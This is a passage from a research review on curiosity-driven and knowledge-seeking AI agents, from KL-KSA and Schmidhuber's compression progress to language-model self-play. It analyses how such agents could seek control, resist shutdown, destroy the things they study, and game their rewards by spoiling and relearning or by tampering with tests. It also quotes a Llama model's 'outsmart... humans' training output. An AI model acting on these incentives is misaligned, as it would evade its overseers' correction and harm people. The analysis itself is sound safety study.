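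The argument does not hold for the entropy-seeking agent in a noisy world. If the agent can find a source of random numbers, it can keep its observations surprising indefinitely, and Orseau accepted that "one could well consider this as 'self-delusion'". The later KL-KSA design fixed this problem, but Ring and Orseau's comparison of the four agents used the entropy-seeking design, so their favorable verdict holds fully only in a deterministic world.

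Even for KL-KSA, the result depends on which hypotheses the designer includes. If all of them are deterministic, information gain equals surprise, since there is no noise to subtract. Each hypothesis then fixes the outcome of every future shuffle of a pack of cards, so an agent that shuffled a pack and looked through it would gain 226 bits about which environment it was in, and could do so repeatedly. It stops seeking out shuffled cards only if its hypotheses include one in which the shuffles are random. The argument also assumes unlimited computing power, because a bounded learner can be surprised by the output of a program it wrote itself.

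Orseau suggested to MIRI that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility that the agent cannot fake, though he said he was not completely sure. The survival agent looks like a counterexample, since its utility depends on its code and not on its observations. The knowledge-seeker is special because its utility depends entirely on its observations, yet it has no use for false ones.

### Control for the sake of learning

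Ring and Orseau thought a knowledge-seeking agent promising for general AI because it does not deceive itself and so stays interested in the real world. That interest could also make it dangerous. It needs access to the world and may have reason to rearrange it, while a reward agent with a delusion box needs only that nothing outside changes its code.

The knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to protect its code, because a simpleton learns nothing. Unlike the survival agent, though, it will risk deletion to gain knowledge. In the hall it passes up the vault and accepts a 10% chance of deletion to read the archive. If it could also read two of the archive's three bits through a safe window, it would still go through the door, where it expects to learn 2.7 bits, unless the risk of deletion there was above one third. A version of the simpleton gambit would also work on it. If someone offered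 it 100 bits of knowledge to become a simpleton afterwards, it would accept as long as it expected to learn fewer than 100 bits otherwise.

The workshop is an example of how KL-KSA comes to seek control. In the original hall, the workshop is worth 0 bits to the agent. That changes if one setting, 101, opens a second archive of six unknown bits and the agent knows this. Once the agent enters the setting, which takes three presses, the display shows those bits in place of the panel, and the agent has nine steps left to read them. The workshop is now worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 bits, twice as much as the original archive, so the agent goes there and takes control of the panel.

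The agent wants only the one setting, and only for the information it reveals. If someone permanently opened the second archive and moved its display to the vault, the vault would be worth 6 bits with no risk, and the agent would leave the panel alone. Its power-seeking is therefore instrumental. Outside the hall, this may not be very reassuring, because telescopes, laboratories, electricity and computers all help an agent learn, as does getting rid of anyone who restricts its experiments. A designer could reduce the incentive to seek power by providing data freely, but only for questions the agent can answer without acting.

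The utility also doesn't protect the things the agent studies. It depends only on the agent's beliefs, so harm to an animal or a person doesn't matter unless it affects what the agent will learn. Suppose the agent gets 3 bits from cutting open a living sample, which destroys it, and 1 bit a day from watching it. With five days left, watching gives 5 bits, so the agent won't cut the sample open right away. But it will do so on the last day if that would still add more than another day's watching. The agent keeps a thing intact only as long as it can learn more that way, and anyone who claims that curiosity would protect people has to account for this.

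### A limited supply of knowledge

The survival agent can receive reward at every step forever. An agent rewarded for information gain may not be able to, because each gain is a reduction in its uncertainty. If the entropy of its beliefs falls from 10 bits to 7 and then to 3, it has gained 3 bits and then 4. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the total expected gain over the agent's life is at most the entropy of its prior. Cohen and colleagues rely in both papers on this total being finite when the prior has finite entropy.

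This limits how much the agent can lose by being shut down. In a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, where each tile is equally likely to be any of four kinds, the agent can learn 2 bits about each tile and 200 in all. If it is shut down at the start, it loses up to 200 bits. After it has learned 190, it can lose at most 10, and once it knows the whole grid it has nothing to lose. A survival agent with a fixed horizon has as much to lose late in its life as at the start.

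But having less left to learn does not by itself make the agent comply. If only blocking the shutdown preserves some chance of learning the last tenth of a bit, an agent that cares about nothing else will block it. Having less to learn changes the agent's choice only if resisting also makes it lose something that does not shrink at the same rate. Suppose the designers add a penalty worth 5 bits for interfering with the off switch. If interference is sure to succeed, the agent will interfere while it expects to learn more than 5 further bits, and after that it will let them switch it off. They could also offer it 5 bits of new data just before a shutdown, which would be enough to make it comply from the same point on.

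Whether the supply of information is finite depends on the prior. KL-KSA works with any prior over a countable set of environments, so the design doesn't guarantee a finite supply, and the kind of prior that Orseau and colleagues single out may not either. The usual universal prior, like AIXI's, gives an environment a weight of about 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length of its shortest program. This prior has infinite entropy. To see how that can happen in a simpler case, suppose the probability that the world takes *n* bits to describe is proportional to 1/*n*². The expected number of bits is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. Very complicated worlds are improbable, but still likely enough to make the expected amount to learn infinite.

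A slightly steeper prior solves the problem. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 agent uses weights proportional to 2^(−*K*(1+ε)), with ε above zero, which they say they chose to make the entropy finite. A designer who wanted to limit the total information an agent seeks would have to do the same, and would also have to avoid hypotheses that vary continuously. The coin of unknown bias has infinitely many possible biases, and each doubling of the number of flips adds about half a bit of information, so the total grows without limit. Even a finite total could be enormous, since describing a hundred tiles takes 200 bits.

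### Explorers that work for reward

Knowledge-seeking can also be one part of a reward-seeking agent. AIXI may stop exploring too early, as in the two-action example, and occasional bursts of curiosity can correct this. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) combines reward-seeking with such bursts in an agent called BayesExp, which Leike later updated.

The updated BayesExp first calculates how much information it could expect to gain by acting as KL-KSA would. If the expected gain is above a threshold, it acts that way for one effective horizon; otherwise, it maximises reward. The effective horizon is the stretch of future steps that holds nearly all the weight in the agent's planning. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 299 steps hold 95% of the weight. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent eventually investigates smaller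 and smaller uncertainties, but its bursts of exploration still become rarer because its prior has finite entropy. Between bursts, its beliefs about the effects of every course of action are approximately right, and its average shortfall from the best possible reward tends to zero, a property called weak asymptotic optimality.

Orseau proved that his 2011 explorer meets the stronger standard. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 agent, Inq, meets the same standard for reward instead. At each step, the more Inq expects to learn, the more likely it is to take an exploratory action. It considers expeditions of every length and does not commit in advance to finishing one. If its horizon is bounded, the value of its behavior approaches the best possible in every computable environment, including noisy ones. Nobody had known before whether any agent could achieve this.

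A year later the same three researchers proved that this kind of success leads to the agent's destruction or incapacity. Their theorem covers every agent that is sure to become asymptotically optimal whichever computable environment it is in. Its one condition, the "No Heaven Assumption", is that the true environment offers no way to get close to the maximum reward for ever. If the agent is strongly optimal, then with probability 1 any given event will either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that after a certain time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than some fixed probability. If the agent is weakly optimal, the event either happens or such opportunities stop coming up regularly.

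The proof considers an agent that has tried something only a finite number of times. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but would give it maximum reward for ever after one more try. An agent that never made that try would fall short there, so an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments has to make it. The same argument applies after each try, so the agent tries everything infinitely often. If one of those things has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 tries and zero chance of surviving for ever. Such an agent would even have to test whether it could fly by jumping from high enough, which one of the three researchers recalls wondering about himself as a child. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

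An agent escapes destruction only by losing the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation. Good defenses against other people would not be enough, because the definition concerns what the agent could bring about by its own actions. Cohen and colleagues point out that even a pen gives a person the ability to destroy themselves.

The theorem applies to the flooding of a town or the death of everyone in it as well as to the agent's own destruction. If the agent remains able to cause such an event, it will eventually do so, without malice and with no expectation of gain beyond the remote possibility that something wonderful would follow.

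KL-KSA does not maximise reward, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. It does apply to BayesExp and Inq, which explore as KL-KSA does. Cohen and colleagues add that these two agents are destroyed or incapacitated even if the No Heaven Assumption fails. This is compatible with KL-KSA's avoidance of traps, because the agent stays out of traps it has identified, but an action whose effects it does not know may be both informative and fatal.

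The 2020 paper includes a test in a 10 by 10 maze where each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that stepped into a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. BayesExp, Inq and a Thompson sampling agent, which acts for a while as if one randomly chosen hypothesis were true, all explored until they fell into a trap. A fourth agent, Mentee, also measures how much it expects to learn, but uses that estimate to decide when to hand control to a mentor. In this test, the mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of its steps, and over 20 runs it earned more reward on average than the other three agents and the mentor.

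Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. Here expected information gain gives the agent a reason to ask for help but not to take control. Asking for help protects Mentee only while it explores, and only if the mentor can be trusted not to do anything disastrous. Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalised wrongly from what it had learned.

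## The agent rewarded for compressing its history better

The ideal knowledge-seeker needs unlimited computing power. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, developed a related objective for learners with limited computing power. His agent records everything that happens to it and looks for shorter ways to store the record. Whenever it finds one, it earns reward for the bits saved, a quantity called compression progress.

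The theory treats a short description of data as an explanation of it. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the example of falling apples. An observer who knows Newton's law of gravity can store the law instead of recording the position of every apple at every moment. Einstein's theory saves more bits because it accounts for small deviations from Newton's predictions.

### From errors to improvements

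Schmidhuber's first curious agent, in 1990, had one neural network that predicted what the agent would sense and another that chose its actions. The second network received reward in proportion to the first one's errors, on the assumption that the predictor would improve wherever its errors were large. But errors in predicting random noise stay large, so the agent could keep watching noise indefinitely, as the entropy-seeking agent does. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem.

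In 1991 Schmidhuber began to reward improvement instead. In one design, a separate network estimated how reliable the predictions were, and the reward was the change in reliability, positive or negative. In another, a network learned to forecast how much the predictor would change, and the reward was the absolute value of that forecast. Noise changes a predictor in opposite directions that roughly cancel, so the forecast change is small. A 1995 version rewarded information gain, and from 1997 two programs bet against each other on the results of experiments. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* reviews all of these systems as approximations to the general theory, which came only in 2006.

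A universal agent such as AIXI could discover whether curiosity helped it earn outside reward. Schmidhuber argues for building curiosity into an agent with limited resources because discovering this from scratch would take too much of them, especially when outside rewards are rare. In his experiments, curiosity helped agents collect outside reward faster. He concedes that one can always design an environment in which curiosity does harm.

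### One cycle

Let *h* be the agent's history and *p* its compressor, a program that can reproduce the history exactly. *C*(*p*, *h*) is the number of bits needed to store the history this way, including the program itself and a correction wherever its predictions fail. The reward is the old length minus the new one:

$$r_{t+1}=C(p_t,\,h_{t+1})-C(p_{t+1},\,h_{t+1})$$

Both compressors have to work on the same history. Otherwise the agent would lose reward whenever a new observation made the record longer.

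The archive in the hall with four rooms is a small example. Suppose the agent's compressor has no rule for repetition yet, and that we count only the bits the agent sees.

1. The controller, which is the part of the agent that chooses actions, presses a button.
2. The agent stores the press and the bit it then sees. After twelve steps it has seen, say, 011011011011.
3. The old compressor stores these bits as they are, which takes 12 bits.
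4. A learning algorithm finds that the first three bits and an instruction to repeat them reproduce the whole record. If the instruction takes *c* bits, the new length is 3 + *c*.
5. The controller receives the difference, 9 − *c*, and learns to favor the actions that led to it.

If *c* is 4, the reward is 5 bits. In Schmidhuber's scheme the compressor runs alongside the controller and may need many steps to find an improvement, so the reward can arrive long after the actions that led to it.

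If the compressor already has rules for the vault's zeros and for how the workshop's display copies the presses, the agent can make further progress only in the archive. The expected progress there is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 bits, so the agent enters despite the 10% risk of deletion.

### Noise, dark rooms and information gain

Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, calls data beautiful to an observer who can store it in few bits, and interesting while that number is falling. A dark room is boring in this sense because it soon becomes perfectly predictable, and its description then can't get any shorter. A screen full of noise is boring because it has no shorter description to find. A song is also boring if the listener has just heard it ten times, or if its rhythm and harmony are so strange that the listener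 can find no pattern in them.

Most data are partly noise. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, storing 1,000 flips takes 1,000 bits uncompressed, or about 470 bits with a code suited to the coin, plus a few bits to state the bias. The agent is therefore rewarded for saving over 500 bits when it learns the bias. Each later flip still takes 0.47 bits on average to store, and no compressor can reduce that, so the agent gets no reward for further flips.

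Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove a general version of this limit and test it. Their program divided its training between 24 kinds of learnable grid puzzle and 8 kinds of noise. It spent 50% of its training on noise when rewarded for prediction errors, and 22% when rewarded for progress on a separate test. Choosing at random would have meant 25%, so rewarding progress kept the program from favoring noise but did little to make it avoid noise.

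Compression progress also differs from information gain. KL-KSA, the knowledge-seeking agent, gains 3 bits the first time it reads the record in the archive. The compression agent gains nothing, because three arbitrary bits still take three bits to store. It makes progress only if the record repeats often enough to save more bits than the rule adds, which happens at the eighth bit if *c* is 4. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) explains the difference more generally by noting that information gain does not usually count the length of the model.

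An agent can also make progress without observing anything new. An ideal knowledge-seeker has already drawn every conclusion its data allow, but a limited learner may find a pattern in data it stored long ago. The digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, though a very short program computes all of them. An agent that had stored a million digits and then found this program would earn a very large reward. Schmidhuber therefore lists two "ways of having fun": compressing old data better, and creating new data that the agent can learn to compress.

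### Puzzles the agent sets for itself

A limited learner can also create data whose pattern it cannot see until it gives itself the answer. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) credits this objection to Steve Rayhawk. The answer here is the seed of a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a short seed into a long sequence that looks random to anyone without the seed.

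Suppose the agent has the generator expand an unread 1,000-bit seed into a sequence of 2,000 bits. It stores the sequence but can find no pattern in it. Then it reads the seed and replaces the sequence with the seed and the generator's short program, which saves nearly 1,000 bits. It can do this again with a new seed, or get a larger reward by generating a longer sequence. Looks remarks that most people would find such progress very uninteresting.

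Whether the trick works depends on whether the agent's measure of compression includes computing time. If it doesn't, the agent can store roughly the first 1,000 bits of the sequence and an instruction to try every seed until one matches. That is already as short as storing the seed, so reading the seed earns no reward. But Schmidhuber also offers a measure that includes time, in which halving the compressor's running time counts as much as saving one bit. Looks estimates that under this measure the seed would save only about log₂(1,000), or 10 bits.

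That estimate seems too low. Trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seeds adds about 1,000 bits to the total, and the agent still has to store about 1,000 bits of the sequence to recognise the right seed. The total is then slightly over 2,000 bits, which is no better than storing the sequence as it is. Reading the seed therefore still saves nearly 1,000 bits, and counting computation time seems to leave the incentive in place. Looks himself points out that the theory is meant for agents too limited to try every seed. He suggests giving each kind of data a weight in advance, with zero for sequences like this one and more for books or human faces. This would work only as far as the designer could foresee which data an agent might produce.

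The agent can create some puzzles without a generator, because the general theory counts its actions as part of its history. Schmidhuber expects such agents to invent new patterns of movement, such as dances, even if they sense nothing in return. In the vault, the agent could press 011 four times and earn 5 bits, with no risk, when its compressor found the repetition. It would still prefer the archive, where it could do the same and also read the record.

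A delusion box would make all of this easier. The ideal knowledge-seeker has no use for one, but the compression agent's controller can use it to supply patterns that its compressor has not yet learned. With a box, some storage and a reliable power supply, the agent would need very little from the rest of the world.

### Spoiling the compressor and repairing it

The agent might also try to earn the same reward twice by deleting a rule and relearning it. Suppose it has used the rule for repetition to compress the archive from 12 bits to 7. Deleting the rule returns the history to 12 bits and loses the agent 5 bits of reward, and relearning it earns those 5 bits back. The agent therefore gains nothing overall, as long as the reward counts losses as well as gains and covers the whole history.

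Real systems have not met the second condition. Testing a compressor on the agent's whole history takes longer as that history grows, so Schmidhuber's own implementations tested it only on parts. He warns that a decline on earlier parts may then go unnoticed. An agent could forget old material without penalty and earn reward for learning it again. The 1991 design that used an absolute value could also reward a predictor for getting worse.

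Even under the full formula, the agent can gain reward by deleting its rule and restoring it later, because the history keeps growing. Suppose it deletes the rule, losing 5 bits of reward, and then collects 12 more bits of the same record. Its history now takes 24 bits to store. Restoring the rule reduces that to 7 and earns the agent 17, a net gain of 12. If it had kept the rule, it would have earned nothing.

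Adding up the rewards over the agent's life shows why. If the compressor starts out empty, the sum is

$$\text{total reward}=\text{cost of storing each observation when it arrived}-\text{final length of the history}$$

The agent earns the most reward if its compressor is poor while data come in and good at the end. It can arrange this by delaying learning, without damaging anything. In the archive, a compressor that adopts the rule at the eighth bit earns 1 bit in total, while one that waits for the twelfth earns 5. Schmidhuber rejects discounting later rewards, so waiting does not in itself reduce the reward. All this follows from the definition, but he does not report seeing the behavior. In his basic scheme the controller cannot edit the compressor, but the agents he built from 1997 on could learn when to learn.

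Those agents also had a safeguard. Each of the two programs could propose an experiment and bet on its result, and the other could accept or decline the bet. The winner took its reward from the loser, so their combined reward was always zero. If one program kept setting puzzles only it could answer, the other would presumably stop betting. Computation also took time, which lowered each program's reward per unit of time and favored patterns that were easy to learn.

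Mittal and Gupta close the gap in another way, by measuring progress on a fixed set of test data, the "sealed audit", which the agent cannot choose, alter or inspect. If its error on the test goes from 5 to 3, then to 4, then to 2, its rewards are 2, −1 and 2. They add up to 3, the overall fall from 5 to 2, and the total reward equals the overall fall for any sequence of errors. The agent therefore earns no net reward by spoiling the compressor and repairing it, whatever it collects in between. If the test is only a sample of the data that matter, the total can overstate real improvement by at most twice the sample's largest error, however long the agent runs.

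Their experiments show how the protection fails when a designer drops one of its conditions:

- When a program moved back and forth between better and worse states and the reward ignored losses, it earned 1.42 although its error had not improved.
- When the program was scored on data it had selected for itself, its measured progress was about 29, against 0.7 on the sealed test.
- When a program could ask for its exact score 8,000 times on a test of 200 items, it learned to exploit the test in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores, among other ways of revealing less, prevented this.

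The drawback is that the designer now decides what is worth learning, and the agent gets no reward for discoveries that do not help on the test. The method also does not make an agent safe, as Mittal and Gupta acknowledge. It assumes that the agent cannot alter the test, and an agent that could replace the test with one offering more progress would have a reason to do so.

### Computing power and a longer life

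The objective does not directly reward control over the world. An agent that took over a city would be rewarded only if its history became easier to compress. But control is useful for getting new data, time and computing power.

Schmidhuber mentions one of these himself. The agent maximises the total reward it expects before it dies, and he notes that this can include acting to extend its life. The incentive to survive lasts as long as the agent expects to make further progress.

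The definition of the reward makes computing power valuable to the agent. Suppose the agent can find a pattern in its stored data only by testing 2⁵⁰ programs. At a million programs a second, the search would take about 36 years. A machine a thousand times faster would finish in 13 days. If the agent expects to run for one year, it can earn the reward for finding this pattern only by getting the faster machine.

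One of Schmidhuber's safeguards for practical systems is that an improved compressor should use no more computation per prediction than the old one, so the agent cannot earn reward just by running a bigger model. But this limit does not cover the algorithm that searches for a better compressor, which he allows to be much slower. More hardware would still speed up that search. A designer could limit the search as well, though an agent with access to other computers might run it there.

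### Guessing where the next discovery lies

The agent learns how much compression progress some data offer only after compressing them, so it needs a forecast to decide what to study next. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as expected future compression progress, and ask whether past progress can predict it.

Imagine a graph of the shortest description found so far against the effort spent looking. The line is flat while the search finds nothing and drops at each discovery. The distance from the last drop to the present is the stagnation length, *s*. For an object of *n* bits, they prove that the chance of any further drop is about

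$$2^{-s+O(\log n)}$$

Each extra unit of stagnation therefore halves the chance. The size and number of earlier discoveries hardly matter, whereas many existing systems rely mainly on the size of the latest one. The second term in the exponent can multiply the chance by some power of the object's length, so the formula is informative only when the stagnation is long compared with log *n*.

The result depends on what kinds of object the world contains. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three assumptions:

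- Under the length prior, objects come from typing bits at random.
- Under the algorithmic prior, they come from typing random programs and running them. Further progress is then more likely, and the expected amount grows with the square of the room left for compression. With 41 bits of room, it is about 410 times as large as under the length prior.
- The speed prior also penalises programs that take a long time. The expected further progress is then close to zero, because any quick way to shorten the object would already have turned up.

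The theory's scale for effort is so steep that most of its running times are physically impossible. To check whether the pattern holds for realistic times, the researchers ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, for at most 100,000 steps each. They ran about 120 million programs in a system that rewrites strings of letters, 34 million in a row of cells that follows a fixed rule, and 2.3 billion in a minimal programming language. In all three, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less progress remained on average. The results under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory.

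This supports the simple rule that an agent should keep putting its effort into whatever has recently yielded a discovery. The rule has not been tested on an agent that chooses what to study. It also would not stop such an agent from working on puzzles it had set itself, because an agent that revealed a new seed to itself every hour would always have made progress recently.

### Whether the drive runs out

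Schmidhuber expects the reward for better compression to fade in any environment where the agent eventually has nothing new to learn. Outside rewards such as daily food do not fade like this, so an agent with both would eventually work mainly for the outside rewards. On a sealed test, the total compression reward is finite because the error cannot fall below the level set by the noise in the data.

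Without such a test, the supply of discoveries depends on the world. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that endless progress would need objects with regularities at every scale, so that each discovery reveals new puzzles. They give living things, the weather and the Mandelbrot set as likely examples, but have not yet worked out what kind of world would favor such objects. Mathematics may be another endless source, since Schmidhuber's more general agents can also earn reward for number patterns they find without observing the world.

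The agent could keep making puzzles for itself even in a world it understood completely. Each puzzle leaves a seed that cannot be compressed, so the agent would need more and more storage. Schmidhuber accepts that keeping a complete history takes unlimited space, but he doesn't see this as a great obstacle because storage is getting cheaper. Still, an agent whose reward depends on storage has a reason to keep securing it for as long as it runs.

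A fixed penalty for resisting shutdown eventually works on a knowledge-seeker with a finite amount to learn, but it may never work on a compression agent that can set itself new puzzles. That agent can always make the reward for the next puzzle larger than the penalty.

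## Trained systems rewarded for surprise or learnability

No real system can calculate its information gain as the ideal knowledge-seeker does, so engineers who train curious systems use a substitute they can compute, such as prediction error or how often a model solves a problem. Training then favors any behavior that raises the substitute, even if the system learns nothing from that behavior.

### Bonuses for prediction errors

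In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues gave an agent a bonus for its errors in predicting what would happen next. According to *ExTra* (2026), a paper on training language models, the agent made these predictions in a learned feature space, a compact description of what it sees. A second method, random network distillation, soon followed. It trains one neural network to reproduce the output of another, whose weights are random and never change. The trained network makes small errors on familiar sights and large ones on new sights, so its error measures novelty. Both methods were meant for tasks in which outside rewards are rare.

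Prediction-error bonuses suffer from the noisy-TV problem, as Schmidhuber's first curious agent did. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, note that they work well in predictable worlds and fail in noisy ones, as Mittal and Gupta found with their grid puzzles. A screen that shows one of eight pictures at random gives 3 bits of surprise at every step, however long the agent watches. Random network distillation does better with the eight pictures because they soon become familiar, but the agent would still earn a bonus for watching a screen that never repeated itself.

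### Three drives in one world

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared three intrinsic rewards on the same grid. One was for novelty, meaning states the agent had rarely visited. Another was for information gain, and the third was for empowerment, the most information that the agent's actions could carry into its next state. The grid had walls, lava that killed the agent and ice that made it slip. The agent started in a corner and had to pass through a gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid.

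The first agent kept a table of its possible positions and directions, and counted what followed each action. When rewarded for information gain, it discovered the most states over 10,000 steps but often died, because it kept trying to learn exactly how the ice behaved and slid into the lava. When rewarded for empowerment, it stayed where it started and never died. Adding the two rewards gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

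The empowerment agent's inactivity, which looks like the opposite of power-seeking, follows from a reward that measured control over only one step. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right, so its actions could carry at most log₂3, or 1.58, bits of information. It could already reach that maximum in the corner, where the three actions led to three different results, so reaching more of the grid could not increase its reward.

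Mantiuk and colleagues also tested Dreamer, an agent that learns its own model of the world from images. When rewarded for empowerment, it explored the starting room but did not get through the gap. In other, more predictable grids, it stayed in open areas away from walls, where it had several paths available. When walls or balls moved at random, it kept moving to preserve its influence over what happened next. This is a mild form of control-seeking, and it follows directly from rewarding control. The grids contained no tools, machines or people, so these tests cannot show how far such an agent would go to gain control.

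Dreamer also had a trivial source of novelty, because its learned description of the world kept changing slightly, which made familiar places count as new. When rewarded for information gain, it fixated on randomly moving walls and rarely reached a goal.

KL-KSA, the ideal knowledge-seeker, would have stopped getting reward from those walls. The difference is that Mantiuk and colleagues calculated Dreamer's reward by comparing the agent's prediction of its next state with its belief about that state after seeing it. If a wall is equally likely to move to any of four places, that comparison gives 2 bits every time, although the agent learns nothing about the rules. In a noisy world, therefore, this version of information gain largely measures surprise.

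After this training, the researchers gave Dreamer an outside reward in new layouts. It did better in predictable worlds if it had trained on novelty or information gain, and in random worlds if it had trained on empowerment. Combining information gain with empowerment generally worked at least as well as using either alone.

### Influence over another agent

In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) came closer to testing whether curiosity makes an agent seek influence. They placed two simulated agents on a circle. An agent received a buzz when it crossed the other agent, a fixed object, or a decoy that followed the other agent at a constant distance. Both agents received the buzz only when they met each other.

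The curiosity reward, which was highest when an agent's predictor was confident but wrong, did not make the agents prefer each other's company. A different reward measured how much information flowed from an agent's moves to what it then felt of the other agent, and from the other agent's behavior to its own moves. Agents rewarded for this mutual influence sought each other out.

This result supports the distinction between built-in and instrumental control-seeking, because a reward for influence produced attempts to influence and curiosity alone did not. But each episode lasted only 100 steps, and neither agent could use the other to reach anything new. A curious agent might behave differently if another agent controlled access to something new, such as a locked laboratory.

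### A model that writes its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models without any problems written by people. One model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes short Python programs and inputs for them. As the solver, it predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or reconstructs a program from examples. A Python interpreter runs the programs and checks the answers. Training began with a single program that returned its input unchanged.

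The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of several attempts in which the solver succeeds:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The proposer's reward is highest for a problem that the solver gets right exactly once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four and 0 for none. Since it cannot control how many attempts succeed, its best choice is a problem that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, which earns 0.65 on average. With 100 attempts, the best choice would be one that the solver gets right about one time in twenty.

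The method raised the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. The model's mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on code. Larger models gained more, with an improvement of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

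Little of this came from the intrinsic reward. In a test on another model with 7 billion parameters, training only the solver gave an average score of 45.4%, compared with 46.8% when the proposer was trained too. Most of the benefit apparently came from practising on problems whose answers a computer could check.

The formula also rewards problems for being hard now, whether or not the solver would get better at them with practice. If the proposer could ask for the next two flips of a fair coin, the solver would be right a quarter of the time however much it practised, and the proposer would earn 0.65 on average for each such problem. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by running each program twice and rejecting it if the results differ. But a program that scrambled its input in a fixed way the solver cannot follow, then returned one of four values, would pass this check and earn the proposer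 just as much.

The formula doesn't reward control over the world, but control could still be useful because the proposer gets more reward when the solver fails more often, as long as the solver sometimes succeeds. A proposer that could weaken the solver or tamper with the interpreter might therefore benefit. It had little opportunity to do so in these experiments. Each problem was rewarded separately, so training didn't reward long plans. The instructions prohibited reading files and using the network, and a filter rejected programs that used certain sensitive packages. The same model was also rewarded for solving problems, which gave it a reason not to fail on purpose.

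At step 132 of its training, a version of Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-8B model generated a plan for a "ludicrous and convoluted" function whose stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They report several worrying passages from this model and conclude that such training still needs human oversight.

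Much of the passage can be explained by the prompt, which called for a difficult problem to give to a "test subject" as an IQ test. A function that outsmarts its readers fits that assignment fairly well. The passage contains no plan to gain access, resources or protection from shutdown. But it comes from a training run, not a safety test, so it is weak evidence either way. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address how to manage such a self-improving system safely.

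### Rewarding improvement instead of difficulty

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) started with mathematics problems that a model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Ordinary training cannot begin on such problems, because the model never earns a reward. Instead, one copy of the model, the teacher, wrote practice problems, and another copy, the student, trained on them. The teacher was rewarded for the student's measured improvement on the hard problems.

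The practice problems made learning possible where it had stalled, even though the teacher could not solve the hard problems itself. Rewarding progress also worked better than the intrinsic rewards used in earlier self-teaching systems, which often became unstable or produced problems that were too similar. Whether the teacher's problems were clear and well structured mattered more than whether its solutions were correct.

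This teacher would get no reward for the coin-flip problem, because practising on it would not improve the student. The reward also covers a longer horizon than Absolute Zero's, since it depends on how the student performs after a period of training. But it is no longer purely intrinsic, because the researchers chose the hard problems that determine it. Like Mittal and Gupta's sealed test, it works only if the agent cannot tamper with the measurement.

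Even without tampering, the choice of measurement affects what a reward encourages. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes tutoring models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, that were rewarded for how much a student learned. Whether the reward encouraged them to teach or just give answers depended on how the researchers measured learning. For example, if a test repeated the problem the tutor had just discussed, the tutor could earn full marks by giving away the answer.

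With suitable measurements, the largest model beat human teachers more often than any other tutor tested on a set of mathematics lessons. Its reward gave it no incentive to encourage the student or build rapport. The student was another language model with fixed weights, so the experiment does not show what such a tutor would do to raise a person's score.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

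Other researchers add a bonus to the ordinary reward for correct answers so that a language model tries more varied lines of reasoning. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes one such method from 2025, CDE. Its bonus combines perplexity, which measures how improbable the response is under the model, with disagreement among several critics, which estimate how much reward the response will bring. The method in *ExTra* instead rewards differences in meaning between responses, using numerical summaries of their sentences.

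These bonuses create a new version of the noisy-TV problem, because the model can supply the noise itself. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherently. A reward for correct answers limits this, but designers then have to balance the two rewards. Most current methods fix that balance in advance.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that such methods do not make a model curious at all. Their objection is that perplexity concerns the model's own output and not how the world responds to its actions. They reserve the word "curious" for a system that meets four conditions:

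- It predicts what its actions will do.
- It improves those predictions from what it observes.
- It chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context, the text that it can take into account at one time.

They find that most language-model agents fail at least one of these. For example, an agent that stores notes on its mistakes may use them to do better next time, but it does not choose actions in order to learn. WorldLLM, one system that passes, keeps a set of hypotheses in ordinary language and revises them as it acts. It did best when rewarded for prediction error. Rewarding learning progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate.

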